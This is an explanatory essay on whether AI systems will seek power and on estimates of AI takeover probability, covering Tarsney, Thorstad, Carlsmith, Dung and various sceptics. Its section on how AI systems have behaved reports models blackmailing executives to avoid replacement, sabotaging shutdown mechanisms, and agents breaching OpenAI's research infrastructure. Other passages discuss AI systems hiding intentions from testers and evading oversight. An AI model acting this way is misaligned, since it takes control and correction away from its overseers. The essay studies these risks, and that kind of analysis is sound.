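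In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney defends part of the thesis against Gallow and against Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* (2024), an earlier version of the 2026 paper. Tarsney defines an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of results, including gambles such as a 70% chance of one outcome and a 30% chance of another. He considers an agent with random preferences, which may be anything except complete indifference, and no outcome is more likely than another to be its favourite. If one position offers everything another does and something more, this agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position expands on the second's options in every direction, so that the agent can do a little better whatever it wants, the agent is almost certain to choose the first.

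But most real choices open some options and close others. Tarsney proves that in those cases, no ranking of positions by power can always predict which one a random agent will probably choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and the agent has to choose between two kinds of power. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to one-half, leaving one-sixth for each of the others. The table shows how well two agents would do, on a scale from 0 to 1.

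| Kind of power | Agent that finds one outcome terrible and the others perfect | Agent that finds one outcome perfect and the others terrible |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1 | 1/3 |
| Raise one outcome to one-half | 5/6 | 1/2 |

We can't say what kind of power an agent will seek without knowing how easily it is satisfied. An easily satisfied agent wants protection from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to satisfy wants a better chance of the best outcome.

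This problem mostly disappears for an agent that could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position is better for any goal, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents of this kind unless their prospects are already very good or trying to get it would greatly set back their goals. Suppose an agent values success at 0.99 and failure at 0. If its prospects without power are worth 0.5, it will try to take over when its chance of success is more than about 51%. If they are worth 0.9, it needs a chance of more than about 91%. His result therefore applies more to a single system that could plausibly overpower everyone else than to a world with many powerful agents, where attempts to gain power are risky and nobody can hope for total control.

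Like Bales, Tarsney notes that one agent's power doesn't have to come at another's expense, though he thinks agents with conflicting goals who refuse to give way are at least partly competing for power. He leaves open whether future AI systems will have conflicting goals, and he isn't sure how much weight the whole argument for catastrophe deserves.

### Thorstad's objection and the best reply to it

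Many people defend catastrophic pursuit without the theorems, by arguing that developers will probably build misaligned systems, which would disempower humanity to achieve their goals. Thorstad replies that slight misalignment isn't enough to make a system a threat. Nobody would have to fear a system that valued green tea a little too highly, for example. To threaten humanity, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care about something else so much that it outweighed everything people stood to lose.

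Thorstad accepts that training can go wrong in two well-known ways. Developers may reward the wrong thing, as with the boat that circled for points, or a system may learn a goal that works in training but not elsewhere. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys for their own sake and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. But these were simple systems, and Thorstad thinks language models are much less likely to make such mistakes because they understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, what it would do as a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. When he suggested giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sound moral reasons.

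Even a system that seeks power may not seek all of it. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to nation-states, which compete for power but don't usually destroy their rivals, perhaps because they place at least a modest value on the welfare of people in other states.

Thorstad concludes that no leading defence establishes catastrophic pursuit, and he seems to be right. But this weakens the case for concern less than it might appear to, because a takeover requires only one successful system or group of systems. Suppose that developers build 50 systems capable of attempting a takeover, and that each has an independent 2% chance of having goals that would lead it to try. Such systems would not seek power by default in any ordinary sense, but the chance that at least one of them tried would be about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). In reality the chances would not be independent,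 since developers use similar methods, and the other systems might help people defeat the attempt. Still, Carlsmith's claim that *some* systems will seek power over humans could be true even if a wide range of them would not.

The comparison with bank robbery also assumes that AI systems will have values that hold them back, which is the point in dispute. Thorstad refrains from robbing banks because he has other values that weigh against it. Such values will restrain an AI system only if its training provides them and they are strong enough to matter when it could gain near-absolute power. Hardly any human has ever faced that temptation, and good behaviour by a system that could not have seized power is only limited evidence of how one that could would behave.

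This reply doesn't establish catastrophic pursuit either, but it shows that someone can reject the thesis and still have reason to worry. If the chance of failure in training is high enough, that supports the claim that takeover is probable enough to matter, but not the claim that it is nearly certain. Bales and colleagues suggest that both sides should pay more attention to the goals that real systems are likely to have, because what most *possible* goals would favour matters little if developers can reliably avoid the dangerous ones.

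### How AI systems have behaved

Models' actions have sometimes been worse than GPT-4o's answer about cancer. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) reported experiments in which 16 models from several developers had jobs at fictional companies. When a model could avoid replacement or achieve its assigned goal only by doing harm, models from every developer sometimes did so, for example by blackmailing an executive. Some acknowledged that their actions were unethical and went ahead anyway. Telling models not to do such things made this behavior less common but did not stop it completely.

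In the same year, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* that several leading models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Some did so even when explicitly instructed not to interfere with it. The AI agents' breach of OpenAI's research infrastructure in July 2026 is a third case.

These cases refute the claim that AI systems will never act against instructions. They also weaken Thorstad's inference from moral understanding to good behaviour, since a model that can explain why blackmail is wrong may still do it. The shutdown experiments fit Russell's remark about the coffee. The models had a task they could not finish if they were switched off, and some prevented the shutdown although nobody had given them the goal of surviving.

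However, these results have other possible explanations. Developers train models to complete tasks despite obstacles, so a model may treat a shutdown mechanism as another obstacle without having any wider tendency to seek power. The models in the fictional companies may have been role-playing a story that seemed to call for blackmail. Schlatter and colleagues also found that resistance to shutdown varied with the wording of the instructions, which would be surprising if the resistance came from a strong and stable goal. At most, the experiments support a limited form of the pursuit claim, in which some systems sometimes protect their ability to finish a task.

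Stronger evidence would be a system that, across many unrelated tasks, gathered money, computing power or access it didn't need and hid this from its developers. Blackmail to avoid replacement and sabotage to finish a task are both weaker evidence. The incident at OpenAI shows that agents can get past limits in practice, but it does not by itself show what those agents were pursuing or whether they would have gone on to gain power over people.

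The lack of stronger evidence is mildly reassuring, because systems with a strong and widespread drive for power would probably have shown it clumsily while they were still too weak to succeed. But it becomes less reassuring as systems improve, because models increasingly detect when someone is testing them and, as Thorstad himself observes, a system that aimed to disempower humanity would gain nothing by telling us.

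## How do chains of premises yield a probability?

For AI to take over, someone has to build systems able to do it, people have to put them to use, some of the systems have to seek power, and every attempt to stop them has to fail. People often estimate the chance of such an event by breaking it into steps and multiplying conditional probabilities. The earlier example did this with two steps, multiplying the chance of superintelligence by the chance of takeover if someone builds it. In a longer chain, each probability is the chance of that step if all the earlier ones have happened.

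Some philosophers have applied this method to AI by listing what must go wrong for humanity to lose control, and others by listing what could save humanity.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021) set out the best-known chain in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the foundation Open Philanthropy. It concerns what he calls APS systems (for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware"), which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. The last column of the table shows the running product of his figures.

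| By 2070 | Probability, given the rows above | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
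| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's doubts about each step matter as much as his numbers. He gives a 20% chance that incentives to build APS systems will be weak, mainly because collections of specialised tools might do the work without forming an APS system. He expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any situation. But a system only needs to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and ordinary testing should reveal many problems before release unless the system hides them.

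He also doubts that serious damage would lead to total disempowerment. A trillion dollars is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, and people would react to losses on that scale. Companies might recall products, and governments might pass laws or ban some systems, much as nuclear accidents led countries to build fewer reactors. But careful developers could lose business to reckless ones, and a system might behave well for years after its release because it was not yet strong enough to gain from misbehaving.

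The two premises at 40%, on the difficulty of alignment and on the step from damage to disempowerment, could raise the total most. If Carlsmith became certain of either one and changed nothing else, his estimate would go from about 5% to 13%. Certainty that APS systems will be possible by 2070 would raise it only to 8%. Rapid progress in AI therefore changes his estimate fairly little by itself, though it could do more if it also left people less time to solve the alignment problem. By contrast, halving any one of the six probabilities would halve the total.

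In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. His note gives no new figures for the separate premises, but moderate increases in a few of them are enough to double the product of all six. For example, raising the first premise from 65% to 85% and both 40% premises to 50% gives 10.5%. When he tried low and high guesses for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

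Even if every figure were right, 5% would be a minimum, because catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For instance, researchers could build a dangerous system out of curiosity even if there was little incentive to. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for cases like this. His total also excludes catastrophes that involve no power-seeking by AI systems, and so excludes the gradual routes to disempowerment.

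### Dung's five premises

The philosopher Leonard Dung defends a similar argument with a later deadline. In simplified form, it says:

1. By 2100, people will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If they are able to build it, they will.
3. If they build it, some of it will be misaligned.
4. If some of it is misaligned, some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity.
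5. If it tries, it will succeed by 2100.
6. Therefore AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100.

Dung gives reasons for each premise but no percentages, and invites readers to supply their own. Someone who gave 80% to each of the first four and 100% to the fifth would get 41%. That is far above Carlsmith's estimate, and the extra 30 years explain only part of the difference.

Dung calls an AI system capable of disempowering humanity only if it *would* succeed if it tried. This makes the fifth premise true almost by definition, apart from the date, but it also makes the first premise much harder to satisfy. In everyday speech, people might call a system capable if it had an even chance of succeeding. A reader who accepts the first premise in that everyday sense but the fifth in Dung's sense mistakenly doubles the probability. Carlsmith avoids the problem by asking separately whether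 power-seeking would succeed.

Dung's second and third premises depend on how many actors could build dangerous AI. Computing power becomes cheaper and ideas spread, so if one company can build it, many companies and governments will eventually be able to. If even one of them is reckless or fails at alignment, both premises are true. The fourth premise relies on the instrumental convergence argument, so it has the same weaknesses.

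The two philosophers also treat early accidents differently. Carlsmith thinks such warnings have a fair chance of preventing the worst outcome, which is one reason for his lower figures in the later steps. Dung agrees that a failed takeover could shock people into stopping. But he points out that a system able to do great damage might also work out that it should wait until it was confident of success, in which case there would be no warning.

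### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne approach the question from the other end. They begin with a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one of those premises must be false. They describe four ways this could happen:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
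- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** some powerful AI has goals that would lead it to destroy humanity, but people can reliably detect and disable it.

They compare these to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it. A danger gets through the stack only if it finds a hole in every slice. One success is enough for survival, while destruction requires all four to fail:

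P(doom) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(cultural plateau fails | technical plateau fails) × P(alignment fails | both plateaus fail) × P(oversight fails | the other three fail)

The table gives the chance that five imaginary people assign to each story's success, assuming that the stories above it have failed.

| Survival story | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Pessimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan |
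|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| **Humanity is destroyed** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **65.6%** | **21.6%** | **47.9%** |

The strong optimist thinks each of the four stories has a 10% chance of failing, so the probability of doom is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. The pessimist thinks each has a 90% chance of failing, so the probability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. A ninefold difference in their estimates for each story becomes a more than 6,500-fold difference in their estimates of doom.

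These totals are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, while Carlsmith considers the period to 2070. Their totals include extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They exclude a future in which AI governs the world but leaves people free to run their own lives, even though humanity would be disempowered in it.

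They think the strong optimist is unreasonable, because each story faces a serious difficulty. A technical plateau would have to hold even if AI starts to improve itself, and to prevent a large population of human-level systems from becoming dangerous together. A ban would need governments to agree that the danger is real, to value safety above the benefits of AI, and to trust their rivals to stop too. If each condition had a 60% chance given the ones before it, a ban would have about a 22% chance.

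Alignment in this sense is less demanding than it sounds, since AI that was indifferent to people would count as aligned. It might care only about obscure mathematics, or leave for space. But companies want AI that works for them, so if their systems left, they would build others that stayed. Those systems would compete with people for energy and other resources. Oversight relies on fallible people and fallible shutdown switches, and small risks of failure can add up over a long period. If oversight succeeds, developers may also be tempted to build more powerful systems, which the old methods may not control.

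Some of these difficulties are less serious over a few decades than over thousands of years. No ban on a technology has lasted for millennia, but a ban that lasted until 2070 would prevent the catastrophe Carlsmith describes. Someone estimating the risk for this century could therefore accept every objection from Cappelen and colleagues and still give the survival stories much higher chances than they would.

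### Why the probabilities must be conditional

The formula gives the right answer only if each figure really does assume that the earlier stories have failed. Suppose that you can't decide whether the strong optimist or the pessimist is right, and you give each of them an even chance. For any one survival story considered alone, your chance of success is halfway between 90% and 10%, which is 50%. It is tempting to use 50% four times and conclude that the chance of doom is 6.25%, like the moderate optimist's. But the correct answer is the average of the two totals:

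P(doom) = 0.5 × 0.6561 + 0.5 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.33

This is because one failure is evidence about the others. If the first story fails, the probability that the pessimist is right rises to 90%, and the chance that the next story fails rises from 50% to 82%. This could easily happen with AI. If governments couldn't agree on a ban, for example, that would suggest they would also be bad at enforcing oversight.

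Failures could also make later success more likely. The technology that allows dangerous AI might provide better tools for monitoring it. Somebody who gives four separate opinions about the world as it looks today has not yet supplied the numbers the formula requires.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In a 2016 post, Yudkowsky argued that people who estimate an event's probability by multiplying together the probabilities of a list of stages tend to get a result that is much too low. He called this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, for a total of about 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year.

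Yudkowsky identifies three errors behind such estimates. The most important is failing to condition each stage's probability on success in the earlier stages. When Trump had passed four of the six stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction market prices implied 74%. Trump's early success had shown that he was a stronger candidate than Silver had supposed. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know to imagine the earlier stages succeeding rarely change their minds as much as they would if they saw it happen.

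Another error is to overlook alternative routes to the outcome, which make some of the listed stages unnecessary. The last is a habit of avoiding extreme probabilities. Suppose six premises each deserve 95%, but a cautious person gives each 85% to avoid sounding overconfident. The product falls from 74% to 38%. Someone could lower it further by dividing the premises into more stages and giving each of those 85% too.

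That habit can also make the total too high. If the right probability for a premise is 1% and a cautious person gives it 10%, the total comes out ten times too high. Whether the total is too high or too low therefore depends on whether most of the premises are likely or unlikely, which is usually what people are arguing about.

One surprising election also can't show that the method is unsound, because 2% events sometimes happen. Yudkowsky himself says that a low initial probability for Trump might not have been crazy. He also criticised the blogger Jeff Kaufman, who had used a long list of stages to estimate the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, and that he would like to see more examples of the method failing before anyone called it a fallacy. Another reader of Yudkowsky's post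 recalled that the top forecasters in a large forecasting project broke questions into stages all the time.

Judging the whole event in one go has its own bias. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote in 1974, in a passage the blog Farnam Street quotes, that people tend to *overestimate* the chance that several things will all happen, because they start from the chance of a single step and don't reduce it enough. A plan with seven steps sounds promising if each step has a 90% chance of success, but the whole plan has only a 48% chance. Multiplying the chances of the steps corrects this mistake.

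A sensible test is to divide the same question in different ways and compare the answers. Carlsmith, who knew of Yudkowsky's criticism, also tried a version with three premises: 65% that APS systems will be possible, 35% that safe ones will be much harder to build than attractive but dangerous ones, and 20% that the dangerous ones will cause an existential catastrophe. Multiplying these gives 4.6%, slightly lower than his estimate with six premises. If the number of premises had been pulling his estimate down, using fewer should have raised it. But this is weak evidence, because he already knew his first answer and deliberately kept the versions consistent.

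In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives the same three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He suspects that even this is too low because of the multiple-stage fallacy. But the number of stages can't explain why his answer is 17 times Carlsmith's, since they used the same stages. Most of the gap comes from the last premise, to which Soares gives 95% and Carlsmith 20%, because they disagree about how the world would cope with dangerous AI.

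### Steps to doom and steps to safety

Whether a long list of conditions makes doom look likely or unlikely can depend entirely on whether the questions ask what must go right to prevent it or what must go wrong to cause it. Suppose doom happens only if four safeguards all fail, and a person who feels that bold predictions need strong evidence gives 40% to any claim about advanced AI that sounds speculative. Asked whether each safeguard will fail, this person says 40% each time, so the chance of doom is 2.6%. Asked whether each will *succeed*, the person also says 40%, so each has a 60% chance of failing and the chance of doom is 13%. These answers contradict each other, since the chances of success and failure must add up to 100%, but someone who heard only one set of questions would never notice.

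This is a good reason to use the survival stories alongside Carlsmith's argument. Both methods multiply the chances of several failures, and denying any of Carlsmith's premises gives a way to survive, but Cappelen and colleagues shift the burden of proof. While a critic of Carlsmith can point out how speculative each of his steps is, a critic of the survival stories has to say which one will come true, and may find that it is speculative too.

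Sometimes, though, people disagree about how the premises combine. Suppose three things would help, each with an independent 80% chance of happening: researchers find a reliable way to align AI, every leading developer uses it, and nobody else builds a dangerous system later. If any one of them is enough to save humanity, the chance of doom is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If humanity needs all three, the chance of safety is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, and the chance of doom is about 49%.

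The forecaster Eli Lifland thinks that Carlsmith's report leans too far towards the first picture. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he complains that the report focuses on how to avoid a catastrophe rather than how to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Reaching such a state may take several successes, so he thinks the report's approach biases people towards low estimates. Soares has a similar objection. The objection is good where one safeguard can't replace another, as when researchers find a way to align AI but a reckless company doesn't use it. It is weaker where safeguards overlap. For instance, a permanent, effective ban on advanced AI would make it unnecessary to align such systems.

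A model can also contain more than one path to disaster. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses this formula:

P(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

Here *p*₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, *p*₂ the chance that it then takes control, *p*₃ the chance that it is misaligned, and *p*₄ the chance that an AI which seems well aligned can't be corrected later. If all four are 50%, the path through misalignment contributes 12.5% and the path through an AI that seems well aligned adds 6.25%, for a total of 18.75%. A single chain that stopped at misalignment would omit the second path, which is a third of the total.

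Adding the probabilities of separate routes to catastrophe can also mislead, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns. Suppose someone lists ten routes that each deserve a probability of 0.5%, but feels uncomfortable giving any of them less than 5%. If only one of the ten can happen, the total rises from 5% to 50%, so a long list of scenarios is no more trustworthy than a long list of obstacles.

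### Ways to survive that are not on the list

The survival-story method overestimates the danger if it leaves out a way to survive. In a published reply, Dung argues that Cappelen and colleagues give too little attention to worlds with many superhuman AI systems. Some might be misaligned and entirely outside human control, but none could take over because the others would stop it. Dung compares these systems to individual people, none of whom has destroyed humanity, partly because nobody can do it alone and it is hard to gather enough helpers.

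Cappelen and colleagues do mention stable conflict between AI systems, which they class as an extreme case of oversight. Dung replies that, whatever the label, people's estimates of the chance that oversight would work were too low if they were thinking only of human inspectors and shutdown switches. Adding a category called "other survival stories" doesn't solve the problem either, because nobody can estimate the chance of something they haven't thought of.

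Suppose the missing story is rivalry between AI systems, and that this fifth layer of protection has a 30% chance of working if the other four have failed. The moderate optimist's chance of doom then falls from 6.25% to about 4.4% (0.0625 × 0.7), and the pessimist's falls from 66% to 46%. Both reductions are substantial, but neither makes the danger negligible. To bring the moderate optimist below 1%, the fifth layer would need more than an 84% chance of working.

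It is also unclear how much protection such rivalry would give. Carlsmith points out that AI systems with quite different goals might cooperate against people. And if the systems in Dung's example are all beyond human control, their rivalry might prevent extinction but still leave people disempowered, with little say in what happens.

Dung's more general proposal is to combine arguments like Carlsmith's with survival stories. Arguments like Carlsmith's tend to give too low a figure because they miss some routes to catastrophe, while survival stories tend to give too high a figure because they miss some routes to safety. The true probability should therefore lie between the two, and if the supposed minimum is above the supposed maximum, at least one estimate must be wrong. This is a useful check, but both figures have to concern the same outcome and period. They also depend on the opinions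 that go into them, so if Carlsmith is wrong to give 40% to the difficulty of alignment, his 5% may not be a minimum.

### Does one success make humanity safe?

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh questions a different assumption, that humanity is safe as soon as one of the four stories comes true. She accepts this for what Kasirzadeh calls decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover, but doubts it for accumulative risks, in which widespread use of AI gradually weakens society. A technical plateau would not prevent this weakening, because AI systems could still spread through the economy, the armed forces and government without getting any better.

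Her objection raises the total, whereas Dung's lowers it. The moderate optimist thinks there is a 75% chance that one of the two plateaus will hold. If society still had a 5% chance of an accumulative collapse in those cases, the total would rise by 3.75 percentage points, from 6.25% to 10%. The Swiss cheese model omits this term because, in that model, a plateau ends the danger. Vredenburgh would also widen the definition of doom to include a future in which competition with AI for resources leaves people alive but with miserably low wellbeing.

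She also worries about how a ban might come about. Cappelen and colleagues think that AI accidents are one of the more promising routes to a cultural plateau, just as the Hindenburg disaster ended the age of airships. They argue that preventing accidents could backfire. In their example, a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city, so nobody sees a need for a ban, and a later system that can defeat the device destroys humanity. They acknowledge that accidents often change little, since cars kill more than a million people a year and nobody has banned them.

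Vredenburgh agrees that accidents are more likely than careful reflection to produce a ban. The precautionary principle says roughly that governments should avoid policies with a sufficient chance of very serious harm, but a government that applies it to one AI system at a time may never find a reason to stop. Each new system adds only a little risk and may bring large benefits, even if all the systems together are very dangerous.

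But accidents may give no useful warning of an accumulative risk. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks reduced their reserves for years. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures did not lead to stricter rules, and the system seemed sound until it was fragile enough to collapse. Regulators have since used stress tests to look for hidden weaknesses, and Vredenburgh suggests developing similar tests for society's dependence on AI.

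A regulator who deliberately left safety rules weak, in the hope that an accident would win support for a ban, would also face a moral problem, because they would be using the victims as a means of protecting everyone else. If regulators refuse to do that, a ban depends on an unplanned accident that is serious enough to change people's minds without destroying humanity. Vredenburgh concludes that humanity's survival would then depend largely on luck.

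## What is the case that takeover is possible but improbable?

Many sceptics accept that AI could take over but think the chance is small. Finding a flaw in someone else's argument isn't enough to defend this view, because "improbable" is itself a claim about likelihood and needs its own evidence. Sceptics need far more evidence to claim that the chance is below 1% than to claim that it is below 50%.

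### Floridi and the teapot

The philosopher Luciano Floridi is among the most dismissive. In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), he wrote that true AI, meaning machines that think like the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is "not logically impossible but it is utterly implausible". He argued that nobody knows how to begin engineering it, partly because we understand little about our own brains, and that any concern about superintelligence is therefore laughable.

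Floridi (2022), in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, argues that superintelligence being logically possible is no reason to expect it. It is also logically possible that a relative you never heard of has just died and left you $10 million, but you shouldn't start spending the money. He adds Bertrand Russell's example of a china teapot orbiting the Sun, too small for any telescope to find, which nobody should believe in just because nobody can disprove it. Floridi considers "superintelligence could develop" a claim of that kind, unlike "an earthquake could happen" when the speaker lives in Japan. He would reconsider if someone found anything in current or foreseeable computer science that made superintelligence even remotely plausible.

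He is right that mere possibility is no reason to believe something. But we have a better reason to doubt the teapot than the lack of proof. Somebody would have had to launch it, and nobody has a motive to. If several of the world's richest companies were trying to put teapots into orbit, we would be much less confident that none was there.

To turn "implausible" into a low probability of takeover, Floridi would have to show two further things. One is that we would have seen signs of true AI by now if it were coming. He once committed himself to a test. In 2013 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said that many people in AI expected a computer to pass the Turing test within five years, meaning that it could pass for human in conversation. Floridi promised to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if any program won the gold medal in a well-known Turing test competition by July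 2018. None did. But in 2023 Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, who are also sceptical about takeover, wrote in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that existing systems could already pass for human over the length of a phone call. Floridi has not changed his view. In remarks that Public Seminar (2025) published, he called the belief that AI understands things "a new form of animism". He may be right, since a machine might pass the test without understanding a word. But if good performance doesn't count as a sign of true AI, it isn't clear what would.

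Floridi would also have to show that takeover requires true AI, and his own view makes this hard. He says that machines already outperform us at more and more tasks while being no cleverer than a toaster, which he describes as a divorce between agency and intelligence. A system that was good enough at hacking, planning and persuasion might then gain power without understanding anything. Suppose true AI has only a 1% chance of arriving and would certainly take over, but unthinking machines have a 3% chance of taking over if it never arrives. The total chance of takeover is about 4% (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.03), and three-quarters of it comes from machines that Floridi's argument doesn't cover. At best, his argument supports a figure below 1% for thinking machines, but it doesn't establish one for takeover as a whole.

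### Would people notice in time?

Richards and colleagues argue that extinction through a rogue superintelligence is "not an impossibility" but is extremely unlikely. They write that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, by hunting, or by changing the environment. AI does none of these now. People supply its electricity and chips, it can't hunt anyone unless somebody gives it weapons, and people have to build its data centres. Before AI could do without people, machines would have to take over mining, shipping, chip-making, power stations and cable-laying. Robotics is advancing more slowly than software, so Richards and colleagues expect this to take a long time, with each major step giving people a chance to reconsider.

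Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set this out as a formal argument, which they call Checkpoints for Intervention. They gather five checkpoints from various sceptics:

- whether to build superintelligent AI at all
- whether to give up control of the resources it needs
- whether to automate the whole economy
- whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction
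- whether to shut it down if it becomes threatening

People have an opportunity to intervene at each step, so the argument's conclusion is that humans are *able* to prevent the threat. Being able to prevent it doesn't mean they probably will. Many smokers, for example, never quit even though they could before any cigarette.

Swoboda and colleagues think the last four checkpoints are weak because they come after superintelligence exists. Such a system, they argue, could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks instead of waiting for access, and keep hidden copies of itself in case anyone tried to switch it off. This seems hasty, because they infer these powers largely from the definition of superintelligence, and planning better than people doesn't guarantee that every plan succeeds. Systems will presumably also pass through weaker stages first, when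 people may be able to catch them. OpenAI noticed and stopped the agents that compromised its research infrastructure.

The first checkpoint is more promising, but it works only if people can recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both. New abilities have often surprised developers, who still understand little of how their models work inside. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause, no leading company joined. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's memo *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since voiced support for a coordinated halt to the AI race. This weakens the evidence from 2023, though supporting a halt is much easier than carrying one out.

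The more the checkpoints tend to fail together, the less they lower the probability of takeover. Suppose that AI able and inclined to take over is coming, and each of the five checkpoints has a 60% chance of stopping it. If they are independent, all five fail about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). But as with the survival stories, one failure can be a sign of others. If a vigilant world where each checkpoint works 90% of the time and a careless one where each works 30% of the time are equally likely, the chance that all five fail is about 8%. If Swoboda and colleagues are right that only the first checkpoint counts, it is 40%. So the argument fairly comfortably supports a probability below half, and someone with a good deal of faith in institutions could use it to justify a few per cent. Getting below 1% on this argument alone would require checkpoints that are both reliable and independent, and a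 government that neglected one would probably neglect others.

The essay's "extremely unlikely" is harder to apply to takeover for two reasons. First, Richards and colleagues are discussing extinction, and an AI system could seize control without a fully automated economy by using people as its workforce. Second, they argue that extinction by AI should not be a global priority partly because the checkpoints will give warning, but that works only if somebody is monitoring them. They do want some research on the subject to continue, and they compare the danger to an asteroid strike, which they also call improbable and which gets little money. But astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by counting craters and tracking the objects, and nobody has a similar way to estimate the risk from AI.

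### Does training make hostile goals unlikely?

Some sceptics think that people will rarely need to intervene because developers will build safe systems. One version of this argument is that developers will do so out of self-interest, since a catastrophe would be bad for business. Bales and colleagues call such suggestions reasonable in principle, but answer that good intentions are not enough if developers can't foresee how a system will misbehave. The dispute then depends on how well training works.

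In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, "a tail risk worth considering", as Steven Byrnes quotes them in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. They hope to show that a takeover is implausible. They say that even if future systems think too fast for people to supervise directly, it will be easy to instil human values in them.

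Belrose and Pope's main reason is that developers have far more control over a neural network than parents or governments have over a person. Developers choose everything the network learns from, decide what to reward, and can rerun an experiment as often as they like. The training method, gradient descent, adjusts each of the network's internal numbers in the direction that improves its performance. Belrose and Pope argue that a network secretly plotting murder would be using some of its circuitry for something that doesn't help with its task, so training would tend to remove the plot and use that circuitry for the task instead.

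Pope had earlier challenged an analogy Yudkowsky often uses. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet people use contraception, so Yudkowsky infers that training a system on a goal doesn't make it care about that goal. According to a summary of Pope's *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, part of his answer is that people acquire many general values rather than one narrow aim, and that AI systems can learn from a vast record of people pursuing such values.

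*Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* objects that having a network's internal numbers is very different from understanding what they do. Pope replied that the claim was not about understanding, and he has a point, since gradient descent changes a network whether or not anyone can interpret it. A more serious objection is that a plot need not hurt performance. A capable system with bad goals could do excellent work throughout training because it expected to gain from being released, and nothing in its performance would then cause training to change it. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* adds that learning what people value is different from adopting those values, and that success in controlling systems weaker than us may not carry over to stronger ones.

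Chatbots have also gone wrong in public. In 2016 Microsoft had to withdraw its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because users had taught it to praise Hitler. In 2025 Grok, a far more capable chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, also praised Hitler after its developers told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Floridi cites Tay to argue that these machines are too stupid to fear, while MIRI cites Grok to argue that developers can't control them. Both readings fit the facts, and neither chatbot was trying to take over. But anyone who thinks training reliably produces the intended character has to explain why both chatbots failed in such a basic way.

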